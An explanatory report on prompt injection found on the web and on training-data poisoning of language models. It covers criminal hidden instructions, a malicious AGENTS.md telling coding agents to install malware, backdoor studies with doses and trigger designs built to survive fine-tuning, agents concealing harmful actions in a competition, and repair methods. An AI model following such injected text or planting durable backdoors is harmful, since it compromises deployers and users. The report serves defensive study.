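Google searched monthly editions of Common Crawl for known injection phrases, used its Gemini model to filter out pages that merely discussed injection, and had people check the rest. Most of the injections it found came from pranksters, businesses that wanted assistants to recommend them, and site owners telling AI agents to stay away. A few pages made crude attempts to steal data or delete files. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The scan excluded most social media and could not cover email. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security firm Forcepoint found live injections in a separate search published the same week.

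Some of these attackers are plainly criminals. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 post from Palo Alto Networks' research group, describes a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake comments. Hidden text told any AI system reviewing the advertisement to approve it. Unit 42 believes this was the first such case on record, but knows of no confirmed case in which hidden text fooled a deployed ad checker. Four months later, Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security firm Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, Underhill (2026) wrote in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. Unit 42 also mentions job applicants who hid "hire me" instructions in their CVs and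 academics who hid similar instructions in papers to get good reviews.

Nearly all of these are attempts. The closest to a successful crime is a case reported in TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*. Coding agents read a file called AGENTS.md for standing instructions. By its own account, a firm called Forever Security found a malicious one, disguised as engineering notes, in a real customer's downloads folder. The file told the agent to install malware and hand over login tokens. The firm says it stopped the attack before any meaningful damage. It suspects that a compromised website put the file there, but can't show this. It says it later got the same attack to work on both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

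Researchers' demonstrations are much more common and successful. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counts four teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. A demonstration like the one on Manus proves that the entry point was open, but not that anyone else had used it. Dash and colleagues list "real-world incidents" of memory poisoning in products from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but they cite security researchers for all three, so the phrase may mean only that somebody tested a real product.

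### Why the record of poisoning is so thin

No malicious backdoor in a widely used model has become well known. Carlini (2023) said in a talk, *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, that there had been about 6,000 papers on attacking machine learning but "almost no 'real' attacks."

The best-known candidate is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* cites a study that describes the network as a coordinated attempt to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda. It also cites later research that found popular chatbots cite the network's sites. But a chatbot that searches the web can cite a page it has just read, so these citations fit context-time manipulation at least as well as poisoning, and they can't show that the propaganda changed any weights.

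Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had already used the expired-domain attack by looking for domains that had changed hands and whose pictures had changed. In a dataset of about 3 million pictures, they found one such domain, and its new owner was only showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, they checked a few thousand of the domains with altered pictures and found nothing malicious. This is evidence that the attack was rare, but only for that method, in those two datasets, up to 2022.

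There is no equivalent search for poisoned text. Google could find hidden instructions to AI agents because they look out of place on a web page, but a document that praises one company over its rival looks like somebody's opinion. Even after training, a planted falsehood looks like one of the model's ordinary mistakes, and a backdoor passes the usual tests. A developer that found either might not disclose it. Few cases may be known because attacks are rare, or because hardly anyone would notice them.

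There are also good reasons to think that poisoning really is rare. Injection takes much less effort, so a criminal has little reason to seed thousands of web pages and wait for a model that may or may not learn from them. The attackers with the most to gain from poisoning are those who can wait, such as a state that wants to shift what models say about a war, and they are also the most likely to stay hidden. Ordinary criminals probably do rarely poison training data, but we can infer very little about patient attackers from the lack of known cases.

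### The bank's two sorters

If the bank's staff write the labels, a customer is limited to clean-label poisoning of version F, but he can be sure his text will reach the right bank. Someone who posts poisoned comments around the web might get them into the general model behind version P (or behind version F, if the bank started from a general model), but he probably doesn't know which model the bank uses, and he can aim only at a subject such as bank complaints in general.

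The customer can put text into the context of both versions by email. He can't edit version P's policy without breaking into the bank's systems, and his words can enter that version's store of past cases only if the bank adds closed complaints there. Even then, the staff again supply the label.

A dishonest employee is better placed than any of these people. He can relabel old complaints for version F or change a few stored cases for version P. The relabelled complaints have no effect until the next fine-tuning, but a changed case can make version P misplace a complaint the same day.

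## How much poison and how many attempts each attack takes

The dishonest employee has to decide how many old complaints to relabel, and somebody who posts poisoned text around the web has to decide how much to post. Researchers used to express this amount as a percentage of the training data. One earlier study of pretraining assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the data. A model with 13 billion weights trains on about 260 billion tokens, so the attacker would need 260 million tokens of poison. If the percentage is what matters, larger models need more poison, and the biggest models are the hardest to attack this way.

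### A fixed number of documents

Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, and the two smallest sizes also on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset and ran every combination three times with different random seeds.

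Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The researchers measured this with perplexity, a score that is high when text is hard to predict. They had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

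With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, and 500 documents also worked everywhere. With 100 documents the attack failed. The threshold lies somewhere in between, but the study tried no number between 100 and 250. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so the whole dose was tiny:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016% of the data for the 13-billion-weight model

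420,000 ÷ 12 billion ≈ 0.0035% of the data for the 600-million-weight model

The poison's share of the training data was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. The backdoor also appeared after training on a similar number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text the models had been trained on by then. An attacker targeting the largest model needs about 600 times less poisoned text than the old assumption of 0.1% of the training data implied.

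### What changes the number

The figure of 250 is specific to one attack and one way of training. In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share.

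Packing the poisoned examples closely together meant that the attack needed more of them, though. A model trains on examples in batches and adjusts its weights once per batch, and Souly and colleagues suspect that it needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the backdoor. In one test with batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, the attack succeeded after about four batches of 1,024, or more than 4,000 poisoned examples. An attacker who scatters text across the web avoids this inefficiency without having to plan for it.

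Fine-tuning took fewer examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open assistant model, so that it would refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. One model that trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of the harmful requests that carried the trigger and with none of those that did not. The researchers also fitted a formula to their results with this model:

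success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the total number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. As β grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero, so the size of the dataset matters less and less. For a success rate of 50%, the formula gives about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas might fit their results as well, so the exact numbers are less certain than the finding that the number of poisoned examples needed barely rises with the size of the dataset.

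The researchers got a similar result with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they trained to switch languages through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The attack passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. Changing the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the weights, had a much larger effect, moving the number needed from 20 to 90 in datasets of 1,000. Poison spread evenly through the training worked best, while poison placed entirely at the end failed when the learning rate fell towards zero, as it does in many training runs. An outside attacker normally controls neither the learning rate nor the order of the data, so he would have reason to plant more than the minimum.

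The study's main limit is that its pretraining poison made models produce gibberish or change language, which is easy to detect and not very useful to a criminal. Souly and colleagues chose these behaviours because they can measure them in a raw model, before it is trained as an assistant. A raw model will continue a harmful text anyway, so a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers shows up only after the developer has taught the model to refuse. They therefore tested that backdoor only in fine-tuning, and leave open whether more complicated behaviour takes more poison. The pretraining backdoor that made agents run a planted command used the old rate of 0.1%, which in that study meant 100 million tokens.

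It is also unclear whether 250 documents would be enough to leave a backdoor in a finished assistant. Souly and colleagues imitated the later training on a small scale, using the models they had taught to switch to German. They showed these models German questions with English answers. A hundred such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and longer training brought it almost to zero in Pythia. Those examples targeted the planted behaviour directly, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted may not target it as well. Still, 250 is best treated as a lower bound on the number of documents an attacker would need for the backdoor to reach the public.

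### When clean data helps the attacker

Other experiments have found that the mix of poisoned and clean data matters. In *Phantom Transfer*, the percentage of poisoned examples mattered more than their number. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which attackers who poisoned less than about 5% of a set of human ratings failed to plant a backdoor that worked on every request. In both cases, clean data protects the model by diluting the poison. Clarke and colleagues report the opposite effect in their own work, where a poison did almost nothing until they diluted it.

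The researchers began with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, and told one copy to answer only in German. They then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael, and kept only the replies that consisted of numbers, so no German words entered the data. Earlier research had shown that a model can pass a trait to a copy of itself through unrelated data like this, an effect called subliminal learning. It did not seem to work here, since a fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of Michael's lists never answered in German.

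Then Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. With the same 5,000 poisoned lists, the student now answered in German to 72.0% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Longer training on the poison alone had no such effect, and twenty times as much poison without clean data produced at most 4.0% German answers. When they held the dataset at 30,000 lists and varied the share that was poisoned, the rate of German answers was zero with no poison, rose to 58.7% at 30% poison, and fell to zero at 100%.

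This happens because every poisoned list contains both the name Michael and a request for numbers, so training can attach German to either. The request makes up much more of the prompt, and a small adjustment there is enough to fit the data, so training attaches German to the request. The test questions are about other things, such as telling a short story, so the German never appears. Clean lists contain requests for numbers without German, so only the name can account for the difference.

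Clarke and colleagues put this into a simple statistical model. The share of the trait that appears when a prompt contains the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c stand for how strongly the training resists attaching the trait to the task and to the trigger, and c is much the larger. With their values of 50 and 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, the model gives

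no clean data: L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 0.03

100,000 closely matching clean examples: L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) ≈ 0.76

These values are close to the measured 0% and 72.0%, but the researchers picked the constants for illustration, so the match is weak evidence for the formula. The formula's general form is better supported. It implies that unrelated clean data (q = 0) should not help the attack, and when Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean lists with general instructions, the German answers vanished. It also implies that no amount of clean data can make up for too little poison, because the term c/n_p remains. Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists even with 100,000 clean ones.

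The effect also appeared with bird names instead of number lists. The researchers trained models on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for the name of a bird, and each answer was one of 208 names from an 1838 book that are no longer in use. At most 10.0% of the models' answers to Michael on other subjects then sounded as if they were from the nineteenth century. When the researchers added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with names from the same book that are still in use, the figure for Qwen3-8B rose to 71.9%. In a small image classifier, adding correctly labelled clean digits raised a backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%.

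This contradicts Souly and colleagues less than it seems to. Pretraining surrounds any poison with vast amounts of ordinary text, and they built their poisoned documents out of ordinary text, so all their mixtures probably contained enough contrast for the model. In the Llama experiments, they added contrast deliberately by including one refused harmful request without the trigger for every poisoned request with it. Once there is enough contrast, adding more clean data may make no difference.

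Clarke and colleagues found that clean data started to weaken the backdoor again when batches averaged less than one poisoned example. The average is almost certainly below one when an entire pretraining run contains only 250 poisoned documents, yet Souly and colleagues saw no weakening. Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, and nearly all their language-model experiments trained small adapters on two small models, so the discrepancy may just reflect different conditions.

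An attacker on fine-tuning usually doesn't need to supply clean examples for contrast, because the training set already contains them. If the employee adds an odd phrase to some of the bank's 10,000 complaints and labels them "routine", all the unaltered complaints are clean examples of the same task. If version F learned like GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned complaints would be enough, which is less than 1% of the set. This is only a rough guide, because sorting complaints is a different task from switching languages.

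### What counts as an attempt

Each attempt to manipulate the context either works or fails, so the attacker needs to know how many attempts to expect before one succeeds, rather than how much poison to use. In the public competition, the answer depended heavily on what counted as an attempt. Over three weeks, 464 people attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes. After the organisers removed duplicates and a trial round, Dziemian and colleagues had 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes, a success rate of 3.2%. Contestants could see the model's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted 67,634. Counting only those submissions as attempts would raise the success rate to 12.8%.

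An attack generally counted as a success only if a program confirmed that the model had carried out the harmful action and an automated judge found no sign of it in the model's final reply. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model in the competition, carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about 53% of those cases, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5%, and concealed the action in only about 24% of the cases where it carried it out. Without the concealment requirement, Gemini's rate would roughly double and Claude's would roughly quadruple.

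The right count depends on the harm. If version P puts an urgent complaint in the wrong queue, concealment matters because the attack lasts only until staff notice. Once an agent has sent money to a stranger, it helps little if the agent's reply reveals the attack.

The competition's rules favored attackers, who could read the whole conversation in advance, and this raised the success rates. Attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts when the model used ordinary software tools, 3.13% when it operated a screen with mouse and keyboard, and 2.51% when it wrote code. Contestants' skill varied widely, and a small number of them had a large influence on the results.

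A success rate therefore depends on the test as much as on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 has rates from at least three tests, including the 0.5% from the competition. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports 4.7% for a single strong attack on an older test by Gray Swan, the security firm that ran the competition. Anthropic tested its browser extension against an attacker that combined techniques already known to work, and reports 8.0% without safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

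### Newer models and their rivals

Gray Swan has since built a new test from a later round of attacks. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
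| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. One attempt against Sol was therefore more likely to succeed than fifteen against Opus 5. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards, while the rival models may have had some, so this difference does not obviously favour Anthropic. But Anthropic was reporting on its own product, and its competitors' documents offer little to check its results against. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covers prompt injection in one short section and reports only a robustness score against attacks OpenAI already knew about.

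The test also replays a fixed set of attacks. Anthropic warns that a model can resist known attacks and still fall to new ones, so it also reports tests in which the attacker was a program that had learned from earlier attempts. In coding tasks, that program succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5, down from 7.03% against Opus 4.8. VentureBeat had reported a rate of zero in coding for Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts. The difference is probably due to a stronger attacker in the later test, since Opus 4.8 is unlikely to have been that much weaker than Opus 4.6.

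### Why repeated attempts are worth less than they seem

A low rate per attempt is no comfort if the attacker can try a thousand times. The usual way to estimate the danger treats attempts like throws of a die. If each has the same chance p of success and none affects the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For Opus 5, with p = 0.2% and k = 15, the formula gives about 3.0%, but the test found 2.0%. Rounding can't explain the whole gap, because even a true rate of 0.15%, the lowest that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%. With more attempts, the formula is badly wrong.

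| Test | Rate per attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, fixed attacks | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5, older test | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, older test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 8.5% (11 of 129 scenarios) |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 68% | 32.5% (13 of 40 scenarios) |
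| Opus 5, operating a screen | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% (1 of 14 scenarios) |

The measured figure is lower every time, which means that attempts are correlated. If one fails, the next is more likely to fail too. The last row shows how this happens. The attacker made 2,800 attempts, 200 in each of 14 scenarios, and about 15 succeeded, all in the same scenario. The average success rate of 0.54% therefore combines a rate of about 7.5% in that scenario with zero in the other 13.

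Suppose, as an extreme case, that an attack always works on one target in twenty and never on the rest. The average success rate is 5%, so the formula predicts a 99% chance of success after a hundred attempts. But a hundred attempts against a randomly chosen target still have only a 5% chance of success, because every attempt on the same target has the same result.

Attempts that use the same wording also tend to succeed or fail together. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, those against the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. For Opus 4.5, that is at least 100 times its overall success rate of 0.5%. Because most wordings almost never work, an attacker gains more from finding one of the few that often do than from repeating a bad one.

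A wording that works on one model can also work on others. The attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models in 44% to 81% of trials, whereas none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model, worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which told the model that it was in a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker can therefore test hundreds of wordings in private, on a copy of a similar model or on their own account, and send the victim only one that has already worked.

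Learning counteracts the correlation. The formula assumes that the attacker's chances never improve, but a person who reads the model's replies can adapt. In the competition, successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that contestants were running out of ideas. For some models, successes rose faster once somebody had found a template that worked widely. These results combine many people and scenarios, so they don't show how one person would fare against one target, but they do suggest that the 63% for Opus 4.5 after a hundred attempts is not an upper limit.

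Correlation between attempts matters less to an attacker who doesn't care whom he hits. If he emails a million inboxes and the attack has a 0.2% chance of working on each, he can expect 2,000 successes on average, whether or not the attempts are correlated. (The 0.2% comes from a laboratory test and is only illustrative.) Correlation changes how those successes are spread across mailings. If the attempts were independent, nearly every mailing would succeed against about 2,000 inboxes. If they were correlated because the inboxes all feed the same few models, most mailings would succeed against almost none and a few would succeed against a great many.

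The customer who wants to jump version P's queue has only one target. If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, he would need about 350 emails for an even chance of succeeding at least once, and the staff would surely notice. But the bank's sorter may be like the 13 scenarios in which no attack succeeded, or like the one in which attacks succeeded repeatedly. The bank can't learn which from published averages, so it would have to attack its own sorter to find out.

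## How long each attack lasts and how it is undone

A manipulated context affects only the answers that use it, while a backdoor planted through poisoned training data is stored in the model's weights and could last as long as the model does. But developers continue training a model after pretraining, and many deployers train it further, so clean data might remove the backdoor before anyone uses the trigger.

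### A backdoor that outlasted clean training

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. It then turned each model into an agent that answers requests by writing terminal commands. This took three stages of clean training: about 144,000 sample answers, then 9,369 pairs of answers ranked for safety, then reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks. The backdoor was supposed to make the finished agent download and run the attacker's script.

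The researchers compared two kinds of poison, transcripts and declarations. Transcripts were invented conversations in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the harmful command. They used 32 public chat formats but never the one the finished agent would use, because an outside attacker wouldn't know it. Declarations looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a forum answer or a note on a software change. They contained no conversation and stated as a fact that the trigger calls for the command. The researchers used a language model to write both kinds on thousands of topics, so that what the agent learned wouldn't be tied to one setting.

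They tried each design with both triggers, the company's name in a file path and the rare string, which they hid in a chat message or log attached to an unrelated request. They ran about 1,000 prompts 32 times each. Beside the paper's main measure, at least one success in 32 tries, the table gives the single-try rate, which is the share of all runs that contained the command. These are the results for the 4-billion-weight agent after all three clean stages:

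| Poison | Trigger | At least one of 32 tries | Single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Company name in a path | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Declarations | Rare string | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Transcripts | Company name in a path | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Transcripts | Rare string | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The agent wrote the command about half the time with the company name and about once in 55 tries with the rare string. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance, at least one of 32 tries would succeed 44% of the time, so the successes must have been concentrated in some prompts or some training runs. Each figure in the table is an average of three runs, which ranged from 3.8% to 20.0% for declarations with the rare string. Results for the smaller models varied even more. The model with 1.7 billion weights averaged 51.9% with the company name, but single runs ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

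The clean training stages barely weakened the stronger backdoor. Its success rate was 92.0% after training on sample answers, 91.3% after training on ranked pairs and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rare-string rate was 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5% after the same stages. The first clean stage made the backdoor succeed more often, because the raw model hadn't yet learned the chat format and wrote the command less often.

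Several controls suggest that the poison caused this. Models given the same training without poison never wrote the command, even with the trigger present. The poisoned agents never wrote it in response to 300 standard terminal requests, and when the researchers removed the rare string from prompts that had contained it, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of runs. The paper reports no equivalent test for the company name, such as the same request with another company's name in the path. The backdoor does respond to paths that never appeared in the poison (92.0% after the first clean stage, compared with 92.2% for paths that did), but how far the trigger extends is less certain.

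The paper suggests, but doesn't test, that transcripts teach the model a way of replying, which clean conversations can overwrite, while declarations teach it something it treats as true, which nothing in the clean data contradicts. Whatever the explanation, the gap between the two designs is large enough to matter, because a developer who looks for poison that resembles chat transcripts would be looking for the weaker kind.

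Survival also required many poisoned documents. The full amount was about half a million. With declarations and the rare string, the attack succeeded 0.8% of the time in the largest agent with 50,000 documents, and 1.4% with 2,500. Each figure comes from one training run, so the higher rate with fewer documents is probably noise. In five runs with 250 documents, covering all three model sizes, the finished agents never wrote the command, although Souly and colleagues made raw models produce gibberish with that number.

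### Backdoors that fade

Souly and colleagues took copies of Pythia with a backdoor that made them switch to German almost every time the trigger appeared, and continued pretraining them on clean text for at least 1,700 more batches. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 batches. The researchers compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about the cause.

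In a further run, they poisoned five batches near the very end of pretraining, then finished the original schedule on clean data. The backdoor weakened roughly logarithmically, so each further drop of the same size took longer than the last. Right after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German at phrases that resembled the trigger. Clean training soon stopped this while the real trigger still worked, which made the backdoor harder to discover by accident.

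The backdoor did almost disappear in fine-tuning. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the attack's success rate was close to zero after 100,000 clean examples. The bank's entire set of complaints is a tenth of that size. Training aimed at the planted behaviour, such as the German questions with English answers, removed the backdoor far faster.

These results conflict with the agent experiment less than they appear to. Souly and colleagues planted their backdoors with examples of the behaviour itself, so their poison was more like the transcripts, which also did badly. Their fastest repair trained the model to do the opposite of what it had learned from the poison, whereas the agent's clean training never dealt with the trigger. No experiment has separated the effects of these differences from each other or from the effect of the much larger dose in the agent study.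 The older evidence that Souly and colleagues cite is also mixed. In one study, a backdoor that produced gibberish survived later training, but one that unlocked harmful answers mostly didn't. In another, backdoors in Anthropic's models survived safety training better when the model was larger.

### Backdoors built to last

An attacker can prepare for the clean training. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, imagine someone who plants a backdoor in a model and publishes it for others to download and adapt. They used three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights and taught each to refuse to answer when a trigger appeared in a simple task, judging whether a text was positive or negative. Then they played the part of an innocent user. They fine-tuned the model on clean examples of the same task, and after that on mathematics and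 programming, with some clean examples of the old task mixed in. For Llama-3.2-1B, the backdoor's success rate changed as follows:

| Backdoor | At release | After clean examples of the task | After mathematics and programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words as the trigger | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Trigger tuned for immediate success | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| Direct edit of the weights | 49% | 53% | 55% |
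| Trigger tuned to last | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Results for the larger Qwen model were similar, except that the trigger tuned for immediate success dropped from 100% to 4% in the first round. The backdoor created by editing weights persisted in both models, but it worked only about half the time to begin with.

The lasting trigger depends on how training works. At each step, training computes a gradient, the direction in which the model's error (its loss) rises fastest, and moves the weights the other way. Let g_c be the gradient for clean examples and g_b the gradient for backdoor examples. If the two point in similar directions, a step that improves the clean task improves the backdoor as well. Cui and colleagues therefore searched for trigger words that made the directions as similar as possible. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive a limit on the backdoor's loss L_b after clean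 training:

L_b(after) ≤ L_b(before) + (β/2)Δ² − υGΔ × cos(g_b, g_c)

Δ is the most that clean training can move the weights, and β, υ and G are positive constants. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A high cosine keeps the backdoor's loss low, while a large change to the weights can raise it. In one comparison, rare words gave a cosine of 0.20, and the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 70% during clean training. The tuned trigger gave a cosine of 0.60, and the success rate stayed at 100%.

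The limit applies only while the model stays good at the clean task, which is consistent with the experiments. When Cui and colleagues left the old examples out of the second round for Qwen, accuracy on the old task fell to 81% and the backdoor's success to 67%. With the old examples mixed in, accuracy was 88% and the backdoor's success was back at 100%. Users mix in old data so that a model won't forget its earlier skills. If the bank updates version F every year on new complaints plus a sample of old ones, it may preserve a backdoor along with the skill. If the poisoned complaints are still among the old ones, the bank plants the backdoor again.

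The attacker in this study has more control than someone who posts text on the web, because he trains the model himself and can compute its gradients. The models were also tiny by current standards. Still, the study shows that the usual fading may not happen when the attacker has planned for it.

### Attacks that end with the context

An injected instruction lasts as long as its text stays in the context. If a customer writes an email telling version P to mark his complaint as urgent, the instruction is no longer there when version P handles the next complaint. In a chat, an injected instruction can affect every later reply until the conversation ends or the software drops the older messages.

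The source may last much longer than any one context. As long as a hostile web page is up, it affects every vulnerable agent that opens it. Notes saved to an assistant's memory and false entries in the bank's store of past cases can also affect later contexts. How long such an attack lasts therefore depends on how long the source survives and how often the software loads it.

A poisoned system prompt returns with every request, and needs no stored memory to do so. Most services that sell access to a model keep no record of earlier requests. Instead, the deployer's software sends the system prompt again each time. Someone who changes it once has changed all the later requests, although θ is the same and the model carries nothing over from one request to the next. Guo and Cai define the attack by its effect. If s is the original system prompt and s′ the poisoned one, there must be a set X of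 user inputs for which

f(θ, s′, x) ≠ f(θ, s, x) for every x in X

This is a low bar, since X could contain a single input, but a larger X means a wider attack.

The range of inputs an attack affects depends on what the attacker writes. Guo and Cai found that a plain instruction, such as to lower every score, worked in all five kinds of task they tried. False examples, such as cheerful sentences given low scores, mainly affected inputs that resembled them, though the effect could spread within a conversation. For example, an attacker might give false examples about sunny days and Fridays, then send a few messages that link those subjects to picnics and chocolate. A later sentence about chocolate at a picnic may also get a low score, because the earlier exchange is still in the context.

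In the least obvious version of the attack, every example in the prompt had a correct answer, so someone who checked only the answers would find nothing wrong. The error was in the reasoning, which compared pairs of decimals by treating the digits after the point as whole numbers. A model that follows this method will answer that 7.18 is larger than 7.8. The attack worked well on general models such as GPT-3.5 and less well on large reasoning models, which sometimes detected the inconsistency. Guo and Cai grade each attack only as highly, partly or not effective and give no success rates. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier.

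In the arithmetic task, users could prevent the error only by spelling out the correct steps in the prompt. Asking the model to reason step by step did not help. If an intruder rewrote the bank's policy to treat missing money as routine, version P would keep misplacing complaints about it until someone at the bank restored the old text.

### Deleting text

Once the bank finds the bad text, the repair is simple. The bank restores the policy from an earlier copy or deletes the false cases from the store, and the next complaint gets a clean context. If the text is on someone else's website, the bank can't delete it but can stop its software from reading the page. Conversations already under way may still contain the text, so the bank has to end those too.

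Deleting the text doesn't fix the weakness that let it work, so the same customer can try again. It also doesn't undo what the system has already done, so the bank would have to recheck every complaint the system sorted while the false cases were in use. The bank would need to do the same kind of review after a backdoor attack.

### Repairing weights

The cleanest repair for a poisoned model is to roll back to a copy of the weights from before the poisoning. This is easy for version F, because the bank can remove the poisoned complaints from the 10,000 and fine-tune the same general model again. Rolling back to the general model doesn't help if it was already poisoned, and a developer whose pretraining data had poison scattered throughout has no useful earlier copy to return to.

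That developer can retrain from scratch, provided somebody has worked out which documents to leave out. The agent study gives an idea of the cost. Pretraining its largest model took 4.5 days on 16 processors, and the three later stages took far less:

pretraining: 4.5 × 24 × 16 ≈ 1,730 processor-hours

later stages: about 100 processor-hours

Repeating only the later stages would take about 6% as much computation as repeating the pretraining, but the backdoor survived those stages. As a rule of thumb, the computation needed for training is proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens. By that estimate, a commercial model with 520 billion weights trained on 11 trillion tokens would take about 14,000 times as much computation as the one in the study, or roughly 25 million hours on the same processors.

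Researchers have looked for ways to remove a backdoor from a finished model. *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works without knowing the trigger or what it does. The defender trains the suspect model on ordinary data and a set of unrelated new facts, in this case answers to science questions. The defender then makes the model unlearn those facts while still training it on the ordinary data, and the old backdoor tends to disappear along with them. The version that worked best unlearns the facts by turning the model's internal representation of them towards the opposite direction.

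Rachapudi and colleagues tested this on three models against seven earlier methods. Three of the methods, SANDE, Locphylax and W2SDefense, date from 2025. Before any repair, the backdoors worked 93% to 99% of the time.

| Method | How it works | Backdoor success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| SANDE | Guesses the harmful response, finds a stand-in trigger for it and trains the model to suppress it | 47–57% |
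| W2SDefense | Trains the suspect model to imitate a clean one | 44–60% |
| Locphylax | Plants known triggers and then unlearns them | 13–27% |
| BackFlush | Teaches unrelated facts and then unlearns them | 0.7–1.0% |

The repaired models did about as well on clean questions as before and were slightly worse at predicting simple stories. These results are good, but they come from the people who invented the method, and the paper gives conflicting sizes for two of its three models. Someone else needs to repeat the tests before a developer relies on the results. Rachapudi and colleagues also tested the method only on backdoors from fine-tuning, not on ones from pretraining or ones with a trigger tuned to last.

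Watermarks raise another doubt about BackFlush. Some owners watermark a model with a secret trigger and a fixed response so that they can prove it is theirs if somebody copies it. The paper points out that such a watermark works in the same way as a backdoor. The best version of BackFlush removes the backdoors and keeps the watermark, which the researchers count as an advantage. But if one hidden response can survive the procedure, an attacker might be able to build another that does.

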